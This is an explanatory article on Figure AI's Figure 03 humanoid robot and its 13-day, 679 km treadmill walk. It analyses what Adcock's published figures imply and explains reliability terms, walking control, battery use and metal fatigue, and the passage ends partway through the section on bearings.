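# Figure 03's 13-day, 679-kilometre treadmill walk

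## Figure AI, its robots and the purpose of endurance tests

Figure AI is a company in San Jose, California, that builds humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. It wants its current model, Figure 03, to work in homes and workplaces. In October 2026, Figure kept a Figure 03 walking on a treadmill for 13 days to see what would break. The robot covered about 679 km, according to the company's chief executive, Brett Adcock.

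Adcock grew up on a farm in Illinois, studied business at the University of Florida and co-founded Vettery, an online recruitment marketplace, in 2013, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). In 2018 the Adecco Group bought Vettery and Adcock co-founded Archer Aviation, which builds electric air taxis. He started Figure in 2022 with engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. Figure's Series C round in September 2025 exceeded $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025).

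"The world was built for humans," Adcock told TIME, so a robot that interacts with it as people do could automate a huge range of tasks. But a two-legged robot may fall over if a motor fails, whereas a wheeled one usually stands still.

### Three generations

Figure AI announced Figure 01 in March 2023 with a rendering of a robot that did not yet exist, as Ackerman (2023) noted in *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*. A physical version came later that year. Figure 02 followed in August 2024, ten months after the first version launched, according to Martin in *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*. It worked at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

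Figure 03 dates from 9 October 2025. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that a year later the company had destroyed most of its Figure 02s in an arc furnace at a Finnish foundry, which protected its proprietary hardware and avoided the slow work of dismantling the robots. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, describes Figure 03's successor, Figure 04, as fully designed.

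Figure now lists the Figure 03 at 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) and 61 kg, with a payload of 20 kg, a speed of 1.2 metres per second and a running time of five hours. At launch, The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* gave its height as 168 cm. The robot is 9% lighter than Figure 02 and takes up noticeably less space, which helps in a kitchen or corridor.

At the launch, Figure mainly advertised how the robot sees and grips. Each camera delivers twice as many frames per second as its predecessor, with a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view. A camera in each palm keeps an object in view when the hand is inside a cupboard and the main cameras cannot see it. The fingertips can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure developed the fingertip sensors itself because, it says, those on the market could not withstand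 real-world use. This is an early sign that durability was important in the design, though the company published no wear figures for the sensor.

Figure covered the robot in foam and washable textiles for home use, and lists laundry, cleaning and dishes as its chores. For workplaces, the company emphasizes picking up and placing goods, from small pieces of sheet metal to floppy plastic bags. New actuators, which Figure rates as twice as fast as the old ones, help with this work. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually an electric motor with gearing, sensors and electronics. Helix, Figure's in-house AI model, turns camera images and spoken requests into movement.

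### From prototypes to series production

Figure made parts for its Figure 02 robot with a slow prototyping method, computer-controlled machining. Some parts spent over a week on a machine, according to *BotQ*, the company's account of its factory of that name. For Figure 03 the company switched to moulding, die-casting and stamping, and a steel mould now produces such a part in under 20 seconds. Koetsier's *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* reports that component costs fell by 90%. It also reports that the company shipped about 150 units in all of 2025, then 60 in February 2026 and 120 in March.

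By the end of April, the company had delivered more than 350 Figure 03s and increased production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Abdullahi (2026) covered the announcement on 30 April in *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. According to AlgeriaTech, a small regional news site, Adcock announced the 1,000th Figure 03 on 23 July.

Figure wrote that it had "demonstrated" a one-hour cycle time, which is the pace of the line when it runs well. It went from roughly 350 robots to 1,000 in the 84 days to 23 July, an average of just under eight a day. A line making one robot an hour would produce that many in a single eight-hour shift. The average is about a quarter of the 12,000 robots a year that Figure gives as the capacity of its first line.

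Breakdowns become harder to handle as robots multiply and leave the laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot works eight hours a day and breaks down once in 1,000 working hours on average. A laboratory with ten robots then has a breakdown about every twelve days, and the engineer who designed the part is probably in the room. A fleet of 1,000 has eight breakdowns a day, some of them in customers' homes. Adcock said in May 2026 that Figure would soon lease the robot to households for around $600 a month. At that price, a technician's visit could easily cost Figure a month's income from the robot.

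Building more robots also makes rare faults easier to find. If a defect occurs in one robot out of 200, a group of ten has about a 5% chance of including at least one defective robot, while a group of 350 has about an 83% chance. Figure reports that, with more robots running for longer, it met failures that had been "invisible at a smaller scale". It now has a system for managing repairs in the field and a process for recalls. Recalls are a particular risk of series production, because a weakness in a part's design affects every robot already delivered, and correcting it may also mean paying for a new mould.

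The number of parts makes all this harder. Figure's supply plan pairs 100,000 robots with 3,000,000 actuators, or 30 per robot. If each actuator had a 99.9% chance of getting through a month, and the robot needed all 30, the robot's chance would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 97%. In a fleet of 1,000 that is some 30 robots out of action every month from actuators alone. (The 99.9% is invented; Figure has not released a real value.)

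### What the terms mean

A washing machine can illustrate the vocabulary because it also turns motors and bearings through the same motion many thousands of times. The numbers that follow are made up.

*Endurance* is how long a machine keeps working in one run. If a launderette starts a washing machine on Friday evening and it washes load after load until Sunday evening, its endurance is at least 48 hours. This doesn't measure how many such weekends the machine can work before it wears out.

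That second quantity is *durability*, or how much use the parts withstand before they wear out. Engineers usually count it in cycles. A washing machine's drum bearings might last 2,500 washes, whether those take two years or twelve. For a walking robot, the natural cycle is the stride. A stride is two steps, one landing of each foot, so each leg takes the load once per stride.

*Reliability* is the probability that a machine will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Specifying the time and conditions makes a reliability claim testable. For example, someone could test whether a washing machine has a 90% chance of completing 200 one-hour washes of normal household laundry without a failure.

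The result then depends on what counts as a *failure*, an event that stops the machine doing its task. A burnt-out motor qualifies. But a washing machine may also halt because a load of towels has bunched on one side, and somebody has to open the door and spread them out. This is an *intervention*, meaning any human action needed to keep a run going, such as a reset, repair or repositioning. Some testers would also log a failure and others would not, so a report has to say which rule it followed. Robots raise the same question with falls, software restarts and swapped parts. Failures are harder to count on Figure's robots because they have what the company calls fallback ladders. This software lets a robot with a minor fault carry on at reduced performance, like a washing machine that finishes the load at half its spin speed.

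A robot can also run without a fault and still fail at its job. Figure tested a version of Helix in 30 homes that the robot had never seen, having it make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms, and counted only fully completed tasks. Fox reports a success rate of 56%, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without the new training. These were failures of skill, which a days-long walk doesn't test, and they don't show how well parts such as bearings hold up.

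*Mean time between failures* (MTBF) is total operating hours divided by the number of failures, so it depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a launderette runs 20 machines for 500 hours each, a total of 10,000 machine-hours (for robots, the unit is robot-hours). If five motors burn out, the MTBF is 2,000 hours. If the owner also counts 45 stoppages for bunched towels, there are 50 failures and the MTBF drops to 200 hours.

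People often take MTBF for a lifespan. If failures strike at a constant rate, the chance of getting through a time *t* without one is

R(*t*) = e^(−*t*/MTBF)

If a washing machine has an MTBF of 2,000 hours, a household that runs it for 200 hours a year has a 90% chance of a year without a failure. The chance of reaching 2,000 hours without a failure is only 37%. Both figures assume a constant failure rate, which no longer holds once parts begin to wear. No machine in that launderette ran for longer than 500 hours, so the owner's records would not show whether every drum bearing fails at 1,500.

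### Three reasons to run a machine for a long time

Engineers looking for faults try to make the machine break. They might overload a washing machine, run it in a hot room, replace whatever fails and start it again. They may learn something from a single machine, but a week without a breakdown is less useful for this purpose. Figure describes similar work by its reliability team at BotQ, which runs highly accelerated lifecycle tests using high-temperature ovens and dedicated actuator testers. The team then looks for the root cause of each failure and passes improvements to the designers. The company also hopes to learn the robot's lifespan from these tests, which requires working out how many hours of normal use an hour in the oven represents.

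Figure also puts each new robot through a burn-in, in which it repeats squats, shoulder presses and jogging thousands of times. Burn-in catches assembly faults in that robot before it leaves the factory. The treadmill walk, at about 1.5 million steps, could also reveal wear that burn-in is too short to detect, such as a sound part failing after a million cycles.

A test to demonstrate a stated life has stricter rules, and a breakdown counts against the maker. Before the start, the maker writes down the life it claims, the conditions, the number of machines and what will count as a failure. If it improves a part during the test, the hours run before the change don't count, because they were run on a different machine. To show with 95% confidence that the washing machine's MTBF is at least 2,000 hours, again assuming a constant failure rate, the maker needs about 6,000 machine-hours without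 a failure. Twenty machines could each run for 300 hours to reach that total. This would support the MTBF claim but would not show whether the bearings last 2,500 washes. To test a claim about wear, the maker must run at least some machines for the full claimed life or have a well-founded way of speeding up the wear.

In a public demonstration, the company chooses what the audience sees. In August 2026 Adcock released a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder, which he called fully autonomous. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) noted that Figure disclosed neither a success rate nor the test conditions. The video shows that the robot can climb that ladder, but not how reliably. There is some reason to be careful about this distinction with Figure, since Fortune (2025) found that BMW's account of the robots' factory work was considerably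 narrower than the one Adcock had publicised.

The treadmill walk seems to fit two of these categories. According to the French news site Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), Adcock presented it as a side project meant to push the robot until it failed, which makes it a search for faults. An engineer looking for faults would first have asked for a list of what broke, but what Adcock had released by the ninth day was a time-lapse video with a distance and a step count.

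## The treadmill test and what its figures imply

Adcock posted the time-lapse on X on 19 October 2026, writing that the robot had walked for nine days and covered 348 miles (560 km) in 1.2 million steps. That puts the start at about 10 October. The test was still running when he posted, according to *İnsansı Robot Dokuz Günde 560 Kilometre Yürüdü* (Kalaycı, 2026). Adcock seems to have set no target for the side project. *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파* (이, 2026) gives his explanation in Korean as "Let's see how long it can go."

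Adcock later reported 13 days, about 679 km and 1.5 million steps. If the robot finished its ninth day on 19 October, it would have reached 13 days around 23 October. On 26 October, Schock (2026) still used the nine-day figures in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*. His report and the earlier ones describe a test in progress, so they do not show how the run ended or whether the robot ever broke down.

The video shows the robot walking in a test facility with a power cable attached. A time-lapse is weak evidence of unbroken walking because it leaves out nearly everything that happened. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second covering all nine days would have 1,800 frames, or one for about every seven minutes of the test. The robot could fall and someone could put it back on the belt between two frames.

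The cable means the robot was tethered to external power. 이 states this as a fact, while Le Fil Robotique says only that the visible cable suggests it was not running on its own power. Figure rates the battery at five hours, so the robot would have needed more than 40 charges to walk for nine days on battery power. As Schock points out, the distance therefore doesn't show the battery's range.

### Pace and step length

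Adcock's figures for the first nine days, 560 km in 216 hours, give an average speed of 2.6 km/h. Dividing the number of steps by the same time gives 93 steps a minute, and dividing the distance by the number of steps gives 0.47 m a step. The table repeats these calculations for the full 13 days and for the four days between the two marks, taking the day counts as exact.

| | First 9 days | All 13 days | Last 4 days alone |
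|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 216 hours | 312 hours | 96 hours |
| Distance | 560 km | 679 km | 119 km |
| Steps | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.3 million |
| Average speed | 2.6 km/h | 2.2 km/h | 1.2 km/h |
| Steps per minute | 93 | 80 | 52 |
| Length of a step | 0.47 m | 0.45 m | 0.40 m |

Each leg had taken the robot's weight about 600,000 times by day nine and 750,000 times by day 13.

The speeds are averages over the whole period, including any time the robot stood still, so its average speed while walking was at least this high and possibly a good deal higher. A belt set to 1.6 miles an hour would cover 348 miles in 217.5 hours, an hour and a half more than nine days, so the figures fit an almost continuous walk at that setting. They fit equally well with a belt running at 2 miles an hour and 42 hours of stops.

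If the robot's listed speed of 4.3 km/h is the fastest it can walk, the 560 km it covered in the first nine days took at least 130 hours, so it must have been walking for at least 60% of that time. Its average speed over the nine days, including any stops, was roughly half a person's usual walking pace.

### The slowdown after day nine

The robot covered 119 km in the last four days, at less than half its average speed over the first nine. If it had kept up its earlier pace, it would have reached about 809 km by the end of day 13.

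The day counts are rough, so the two marks may not have been exactly 96 hours apart. "Nine days" could mean nine full days plus some hours, nine to the nearest day, or the ninth day still in progress. If Adcock counted the same way both times, the marks were at least three days apart on any of these readings, so the robot covered the 119 km between them at no more than 1.65 km/h. It reached the nine-day mark by the end of the tenth day at the latest, so its speed up to that point was at least 2.33 km/h. The robot therefore slowed by at least 29% on any of these readings.

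Adcock's figures fit a steady pace only if he rounded the days down the first time and up the second. The distance grew by 21% between the marks, so at a steady pace the elapsed time would also have grown by 21%. He would have had to write "nine days" in the last two and a half hours of the tenth day and "13 days" in the first three hours of the thirteenth. This is possible but very unlikely. Rounding in the distances makes almost no difference, since 348 miles is given to the nearest mile and 679 km converts to 422 miles.

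The step counts are too coarse to show the slowdown by themselves. If Adcock rounded to the nearest 100,000, the first count could be 1.15 to 1.25 million rather than 1.2 million, and the second 1.45 to 1.55 million rather than 1.5 million. That leaves between 200,000 and 400,000 steps for the last four days. The table's 52 steps a minute could therefore be anywhere from 35 to 69, and its 0.40 m step anywhere from 0.30 m to 0.60 m. Rounding alone may explain the apparent shortening of the robot's step.

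A slower belt would explain the drop. In that case, the robot walked around the clock at 1.2 km/h, under a third of its listed speed. Figure's engineers might have slowed the belt to spare a worn part, to try a different gait, or for a reason unrelated to the robot's condition.

Pauses would also explain the lower average speed. At its earlier average, the robot would have needed only 46 of the 96 hours to cover 119 km and stood still for the other 50. If the marks were three days apart and the rounding is stretched as above, the standing time falls to 21 hours. The robot's way of walking may not have changed. If its steps stayed at 0.47 m, it took about 255,000 steps, well within the range that the rounded counts allow.

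Maintenance could account for some or all of that time. If a joint failed and technicians replaced it, the test served Adcock's purpose, and the failure would be its most useful result. A routine inspection or a treadmill fault would also have stopped the count, but would reveal much less about the robot.

The distance may also have been out of date when Adcock posted it. At a steady pace, the robot would have reached 679 km after 10.9 days, so a reading about two days old would produce the same figures even if the robot never slowed down.

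The figures do not favour any of these explanations over the others. A record of the belt speed, including when the belt stopped, would probably be enough to decide between them.

### What Figure did not disclose

According to the trade site Humanoids Daily, which Schock cites, Adcock published no test protocol, no power supply details and no log of maintenance or interventions. It is also unknown whether anyone replaced parts during the run. Le Fil Robotique adds that Figure did not say whether the robot stopped during the nine days, whether it used the wireless charging coils in its feet, or whether one robot did the whole run. The belt speed was not reported either.

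Figure rotated its robots during its parcel-sorting livestream in May 2026, so it matters whether one robot did the whole treadmill run. If two robots had shared the first nine days equally, each would have walked 280 km, and each leg would have taken the load about 300,000 times instead of 600,000. Similarly, if technicians had replaced a knee actuator on day six, neither the old actuator nor the new one would have been tested for the full nine days.

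### How the press read the result

Within about a day of the post, reports had appeared in French, German, Turkish and Korean, and 이 described the video as a talking point online. The German technology site heise online titled its report *Er läuft und läuft und läuft …* (2026), which echoes an old advertising slogan for the Volkswagen Beetle, a car sold on the promise that it would keep running. In the summary underneath, heise online is more guarded and says that nothing is known about any faults.

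The distance and step count in all this coverage come from one source, Adcock's post. Le Fil Robotique labels its article an AI summary of a single Interesting Engineering report. Schock, who also used AI tools to produce an article, drew on Humanoids Daily and a German site that had followed heise online. Schock openly calls the test a manufacturer's claim and adds that truly independent measurements of humanoid reliability do not yet exist.

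Some claims also became stronger as they were retold. Schock's opening summary says that, according to Adcock, the robot walked "ohne Pause" (without a break). Le Fil Robotique reports nine consecutive days but adds that Figure did not disclose whether there were stops. Le Fil Robotique's wording is safer, since a test can last nine consecutive days and still include an hour of repairs each day.

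The commentators broadly agreed on what the walk showed. Schock reads it as proof that the joints are durable, but not that the robot is fit for everyday life, since a treadmill has no stairs, carpet edges or toys on the floor. His claim about the joints goes a little too far, because it holds only if the robot finished with its original joints, and he also says nobody knows whether parts were swapped.

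Le Fil Robotique judges the test from the viewpoint of a factory manager, who already knows that a humanoid can perform a movement and wants to know how many hours it will run without intervention and which parts will fail first. It accepts the 1.2 million steps as an indicator of mechanical fatigue in walking, a classic weak point of two-legged machines. In its view, however, the result mainly demonstrates walking endurance, not the ability to do an industrial job, because the robot carried no load and handled no objects. It would need failure rates, the mean time between failures and the test conditions to treat the test as proof of reliability.

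Schock still finds the test notable because he thinks long-term durability matters more than show videos once a robot enters series production. He advises readers who want help with housework to stick with robot vacuums and lawnmowers for now, and says he will watch for a protocol from Figure.

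## How Figure 03 walks and is powered

A two-legged robot spends most of each step on one foot, with much of its weight high above that foot. It behaves like a broomstick standing on end, which physicists call an inverted pendulum. Once the stick leans, gravity tips it further, and it falls faster the further it leans.

For small leans, the horizontal distance *x* between the foot and the robot's centre of mass grows as

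*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ cosh(*t*/*T*), where *T* = √(*h*/*g*)

Here *x*₀ is the distance at the start, *h* is the height of the centre of mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. For a robot 1.73 m tall, 0.9 m is a reasonable guess for *h*, which makes *T* about 0.3 seconds. The treadmill robot averaged 93 steps a minute over the first nine days, or 0.65 seconds a step. At that pace, an error of 1 cm at the start of a step would grow to about 4 cm by the end. If it were still uncorrected after the next step, it would reach about 35 cm and the robot would be falling.

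Walking uses this instability. The body tips forward over the standing foot, and the other foot lands in front in time to catch it. The controller, the software that turns sensor readings into joint commands, can correct an error by pressing harder with the toe or heel, or by changing where the next foot lands.

The robot also has to balance from side to side, because it can lift its right foot only after moving its weight over the left one. B-Human, a team that plays football with small humanoid robots, describes this weight shift as a pendulum-like swing of the torso. Pressure sensors under its robots' feet detect when the weight passes from one foot to the other. Figure lists no such sensors among its controller's inputs, so the controller presumably infers when a foot lands from the motion of the joints and body.

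### One control cycle

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a neural network controller that repeats a cycle 1,000 times a second. Each cycle starts with the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's body. Robots usually measure body motion with gyroscopes, which sense rotation, and accelerometers, which sense changes in speed.

These readings go into the network, which has 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network outputs a command for the actuator at each joint. The actuator's electronics send current through the motor, which produces a torque, or turning force, roughly in proportion to the current. The leg moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats, a thousand times a second.

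If the left foot scuffs the belt and lands 2 cm short, the robot's weight is too far ahead of the foot, and the body tips forward faster than usual. This appears in the readings within a few cycles. The network's commands change with the readings, so it needs no written rule for a short step. The left ankle presses the toes down harder, which slows the tipping, and the right leg swings forward sooner to land further ahead.

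By the formula above, a lean grows by less than 1% in a thousandth of a second, so balance alone would not require 1,000 cycles a second. But when a foot lands, the force on the leg can rise from zero to more than the robot's weight within a few hundredths of a second, and a slow controller would still be sending commands meant for a leg in the air.

At the treadmill robot's average pace, a controller running at this rate completes about 650 cycles per step. If the network uses every parameter once per cycle, it performs around 20 billion arithmetic operations a second, a light load for a modern graphics chip.

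### Learning to walk in simulation

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (March 2025) is Figure's fullest published account of how it trains a robot to walk, and it covers the previous model, Figure 02. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards.

A robot with an untrained controller falls over constantly, so Figure trains the controller in a physics simulator, where a single neural network controls thousands of virtual Figure 02s at once. The company says it collects years of experience in a few hours this way. For example, 5,000 virtual robots walking at normal speed would together gather two years of experience in three and a half hours.

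Each virtual robot has different physical parameters. One might have a slightly heavier shin and another a weaker knee motor. The simulator also varies the terrain and makes the robots trip, slip and take shoves. Engineers call this domain randomization. A controller trained on only one virtual robot may depend on details that are wrong for the real one, such as the exact friction in an ankle. Training it on thousands of different robots keeps it from relying on any one value.

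The reward determines which way of walking the network learns. Figure rewards the robot for imitating recorded human walking, in which the heel lands first, the toe pushes off last and the arms swing in time with the legs. It adds rewards for keeping to the requested speed, using little power and coping with pushes and rough ground. Leaving out the last of these, the reward at each moment looks roughly like this:

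reward = *a* × (likeness to human walking) + *b* × (accuracy of speed) − *c* × (power used)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the trade-off. If *c* is too large, the network may earn the most reward by standing still, which uses hardly any power. If *a* is zero, it may learn an ugly shuffle that keeps to the right speed. Figure says reinforcement learning alone can produce a gait without the features of human walking, which is why it added the imitation reward.

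After training, Figure copies the network to the real robot without further tuning, which is called zero-shot transfer. The simulator's model of the motors is never exact, so the robot also runs a feedback loop that compares the torque at a joint with the torque the network commanded and corrects the difference about 1,000 times a second. Figure showed ten Figure 02s walking with the same network and no individual adjustments. This is decent evidence that the method works despite small differences between new robots, though ten is a small group and Figure gave no count of falls.

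Other developers put more effort into copying the real robot's flaws. Menlo's *Reinforcement learning for locomotion* describes a fairly standard network and treats matching simulated data to real data as the main problem. Menlo simulates the delay between a sensor reading and its arrival at the network, because a network trained without delays would react on the real robot to a position the body has already left. During training, Menlo gives any information that the real robot's sensors can't provide only to the critic, a second network that judges the walking network's progress and isn't used on the finished robot.

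Figure trains its walking controller in a simulator that randomly varies how the actuators behave. Wear also changes how an actuator behaves, so the controller may compensate for some of it, and a robot in an endurance test could keep walking normally while a joint deteriorates. Engineers would have to check motor currents or temperatures, or take the joint apart, to notice.

### System 0 and stereo vision

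Figure presented System 0 on 27 January 2026, according to Ngo in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026). It came with Helix 02, the first version of the company's AI model to control the legs as well as the upper body. Helix 02 has two layers above System 0. System 2 interprets the scene and spoken requests such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". System 1 combines that interpretation with camera images, touch and joint readings, and sets target positions for the joints 200 times a second. System 0 has five cycles to move the joints towards each target while keeping the robot upright.

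In training, Figure no longer designs separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. Instead, it adapted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement to the robot's joints and proportions, a process called retargeting. The network then learned to follow these movements in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code.

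The approach is not unique to Figure. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba's mapping business Amap, credit human motion recordings and this kind of tracking with much of the recent progress in humanoid control. They found the approach harder to apply to four-legged robots, partly because recordings of animals are scarcer. Humanoid developers benefit because their robots' bodies resemble those of the people they record.

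In the January demonstration, a robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher. It completed 61 actions without human help, including closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took. The treadmill walk lasted more than 4,000 times as long but required far less work from the upper layers, since the robot did not have to find objects or remember a sequence of actions.

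The January version of System 0 used only readings from the robot's own body, not its cameras. It walked well on flat ground, but Figure says stairs, ramps and uneven ground required hand-tuned modes and an operator's help. A newer version, announced with the company's production figures in April, also uses the cameras in the head. Software compares the cameras' images to estimate distances and builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, which the network uses along with the body readings. Figure trained this version on thousands of random simulated terrains, including staircases, and says it climbs real stairs without further tuning. This version came before the ladder climb that TechRepublic covered in August.

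Kalaycı describes Figure 03 as a robot that runs on Helix, but doesn't say which controller it used on the treadmill. Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that Figure published results for a newer model, Helix 2.5, on 17 September, about three weeks before the walk began.

A controller without vision could probably have managed the walking itself, because a belt moving at a constant speed puts the same forces on the legs as a floor does and has no steps or slopes to look out for. Staying on the belt without vision is harder. At 0.72 metres a second, the average over the first nine days, a robot whose speed was off by 1% would drift about 43 cm a minute and soon reach the end of the belt. Something must have kept it in place for days. The robot may have used its cameras, a person or a sensor may have adjusted the speed of the belt or the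 robot, or a strap may have restrained it. A strap would also have made balancing easier.

### Battery and charging

Figure 03 carries its battery inside its torso, rather than in a backpack as Figure's first robot did. The battery's steel and aluminium case also serves as part of the robot's frame. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a capacity of 2.3 kWh and a run time of five hours "at peak performance", which works out to an average draw of 460 watts.

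The company doesn't define "peak performance". If it means hard work such as lifting boxes, a slow walk with empty hands would draw less than 460 watts. The draw would also be lower if the robot keeps some charge in reserve to protect the battery, as many electric vehicles do. But 460 watts is the best estimate from the published figures, and it covers the computers, cameras and cooling as well as the motors.

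At that rate, 312 hours of operation would use about 144 kWh, or about 62 full battery charges. An average American home uses roughly that much electricity in five days.

Figure 03 normally charges through its feet. It steps onto a stand whose coils produce a changing magnetic field, which induces a current in coils in the feet. Figure says the robot charges at 2 kW, so an empty battery would take at least 69 minutes to charge, and probably longer because batteries usually charge more slowly as they fill. On battery power, the 312 hours of walking would have taken about 16 days, including three days of charging.

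Figure says the robot is capable of "near-continuous operation" if it can regularly step onto a charging mat. By the same numbers, it would need about 14 minutes on the mat for every hour of work, or about an hour and a half in an eight-hour shift. A customer who wanted a robot at a workstation around the clock would therefore need a second one to take over while the first charged.

The battery also limits how far the robot can go from its charger. In five hours it could cover about 13 km at its average treadmill pace, or 21.6 km at its listed speed of 1.2 metres a second. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that a four-legged robot has run a marathon on one charge.

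### Cost of transport

Engineers compare the energy use of walking machines by their cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance:

cost of transport = *P*/(*mgv*)

*P* is power, *m* is mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *v* is speed. The units cancel, leaving a number that can be compared across robots, animals and people of different sizes. A lower number means more efficient travel.

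For Figure 03 over the first nine days, this gives 460/(61 × 9.81 × 0.72), or about 1.1. The calculation assumes that the robot walked without stopping, drew its rated average power, and had its listed mass of 61 kg.

The table applies the formula to other cases. The human values are typical estimates for a 70 kg person and include the energy the body uses at rest. The values for Spot, a four-legged robot, come from Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, which lists a 564 Wh battery and a typical runtime of about 90 minutes.

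| | Power | Mass | Speed | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, average over first nine days | 460 W | 61 kg | 0.72 m/s | 1.1 |
| Figure 03 at its listed speed | 460 W | 61 kg | 1.2 m/s | 0.64 |
| Person at the treadmill robot's pace | 180 W | 70 kg | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 |
| Person at an ordinary walking pace | 285 W | 70 kg | 1.34 m/s | 0.31 |
| Spot at its top speed | 376 W | 33.8 kg | 1.6 m/s | 0.71 |

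By this estimate, Figure 03 used about three times as much energy as a person of the same weight would use to walk the same distance at the same pace. The ratio falls to about two when both walk closer to their usual speeds. Spot's result is similar to Figure 03's at its listed speed, so walking on two legs does not appear to make Figure 03 unusually wasteful. The comparison with Spot is rough because neither company says its robot can sustain its top speed for the whole rated running time.

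Slow walking is inefficient for the robot partly because its computers and sensors draw power regardless of how far it walks. The motors also use energy even when they do no mechanical work. A person can stand on a nearly straight leg with little effort, but a motor holding up a bent knee needs current the whole time. People also store some energy in their tendons as a foot lands and recover it as the foot pushes off.

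Power is the least certain number in the estimate. If the robot draws only 300 watts at a slow walk, its cost of transport falls to 0.7, still about twice the human value at that pace. To match the human value, it would have to draw less than 160 watts, including its computers. A full battery would then last more than 14 hours.

Stops would also change the result. If the belt ran at 2 miles an hour except for 42 hours when it was stopped, the cost of transport while walking was about 0.86. Figure may well have had a wattmeter on the power cable, and its readings would resolve most of this uncertainty.

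At 460 watts, each step in the first nine days took almost 300 joules on average, enough to lift the robot half a metre. The robot gains no height on a level belt, so practically all of this energy ends up as heat.

### What the cable changes

Because the robot drew its power from a cable, the walk did not test how the battery ages. The robot also never had to find a charging stand and line up its feet with the coils, which it would have to do many times a week in a home.

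The battery probably stayed in the robot, since its case is part of the torso's frame. If so, the legs carried the robot's full weight. The battery may have stayed fully charged throughout, or it may have supplied short bursts of power when the motors needed more than the cable could deliver. Neither puts the same strain on a battery as draining and refilling it 62 times.

Those missing charges are not a large gap in the test. A robot working eight hours a day would use as much energy in 39 days as the 13-day walk did, and a good lithium-ion battery usually lasts many hundreds of full charges. Figure can also test charging more cheaply on a bench, without tying up a robot. UL 2271, the safety standard Figure is using for the battery, has 23 main tests, which include repeated charging and discharging as well as mechanical and temperature stress.

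The cable barely changed the work the legs had to do, because a slack cable pulls on the body a little but holds up none of its weight. The controller still had to correct every step.

The cable may even have made the test harder on the motors. A robot on battery power has to stand still for more than an hour after every five hours of walking, which lets its motors cool. With a cable, it can walk for days, so its motors stay warm. High temperatures age the insulation on a motor's windings and the grease in its gears, so an actuator that works for five hours of walking may still fail after several days without a break.

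However, the robot walked slowly and carried nothing, so its motors were not working especially hard. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, and so roughly with the square of the torque. A full 20 kg payload would increase the robot's total weight by a third. If the torque in its knees rose by the same proportion, the knee motors' windings would produce about 75% more heat.

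## What a long treadmill walk tests

In 13 days, the robot took about 1.5 million steps, which loaded each leg roughly 750,000 times. Repeated loading damages a leg in several ways, some much more slowly than others. Thirteen days is long enough to expose a badly routed cable, but a good bearing would show little wear.

### Metal fatigue

Repeated loads can break a metal part even when each is far smaller than the load that would break it in a single pull. When a foot lands, the stress in a leg bracket peaks at a sharp corner, the edge of a bolt hole or a pore in the metal. A microscopic crack starts there, and each later landing lengthens it slightly. Eventually too little intact metal remains to carry the load, and the bracket snaps. Die-cast parts, which Figure adopted to build Figure 03 in volume, often contain pores from trapped gas, so the company has good reason to look for this kind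 of failure, called fatigue.

The number of cycles *N* that a part survives falls steeply as the stress *S* rises:

*N* ∝ 1/*S*^*m*

The exponent *m* is around 10 for smooth steel parts and lower for welded or notched ones. Many steels have a fatigue limit, a stress below which they seem to last indefinitely, but aluminium has no clear limit. Engineers usually look for the limit by loading samples up to about 10 million times.

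A leg part that survived 750,000 strides could still crack at two million. The walk might expose a faulty casting or a serious design error, but it could not show that the legs will last for years.

Figure could have made the test far harsher by giving the robot its full 20 kg payload. If the stress rose by a third, in line with the total weight, and *m* were 10, each stride would do about 17 times as much damage. The same 13 days would then do as much damage as nearly 13 million strides with empty hands.

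### Bearings and gears

Steel also fatigues inside a ball bearing, where the balls roll over the same track until flakes break out of its surface. Engineers estimate how long this takes with a cube law:

*L* = (*C*/*P*)³

*L* is the life, in millions of revolutions, that 90% of identical bearings reach. *P* is the load on the bearing and *C* is a load rating from the manufacturer's catalogue. Suppose a knee bearing has a rating of 3,000 newtons and carries 600 newtons, about the robot's weight. Its life is (3,000/600)³, or 125 million revolutions. The 20 kg payload raises the load to 800 newtons and cuts the life to 53 million revolutions.

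If a knee bends and straightens by 60 degrees in each stride, it moves through a total of a third of a revolution, so 750,000 strides add up to the equivalent of 250,000 revolutions. That is 0.2% of the life of the bearing in the example. Only a badly undersized, dirty or wrongly fitted bearing would fail so soon.

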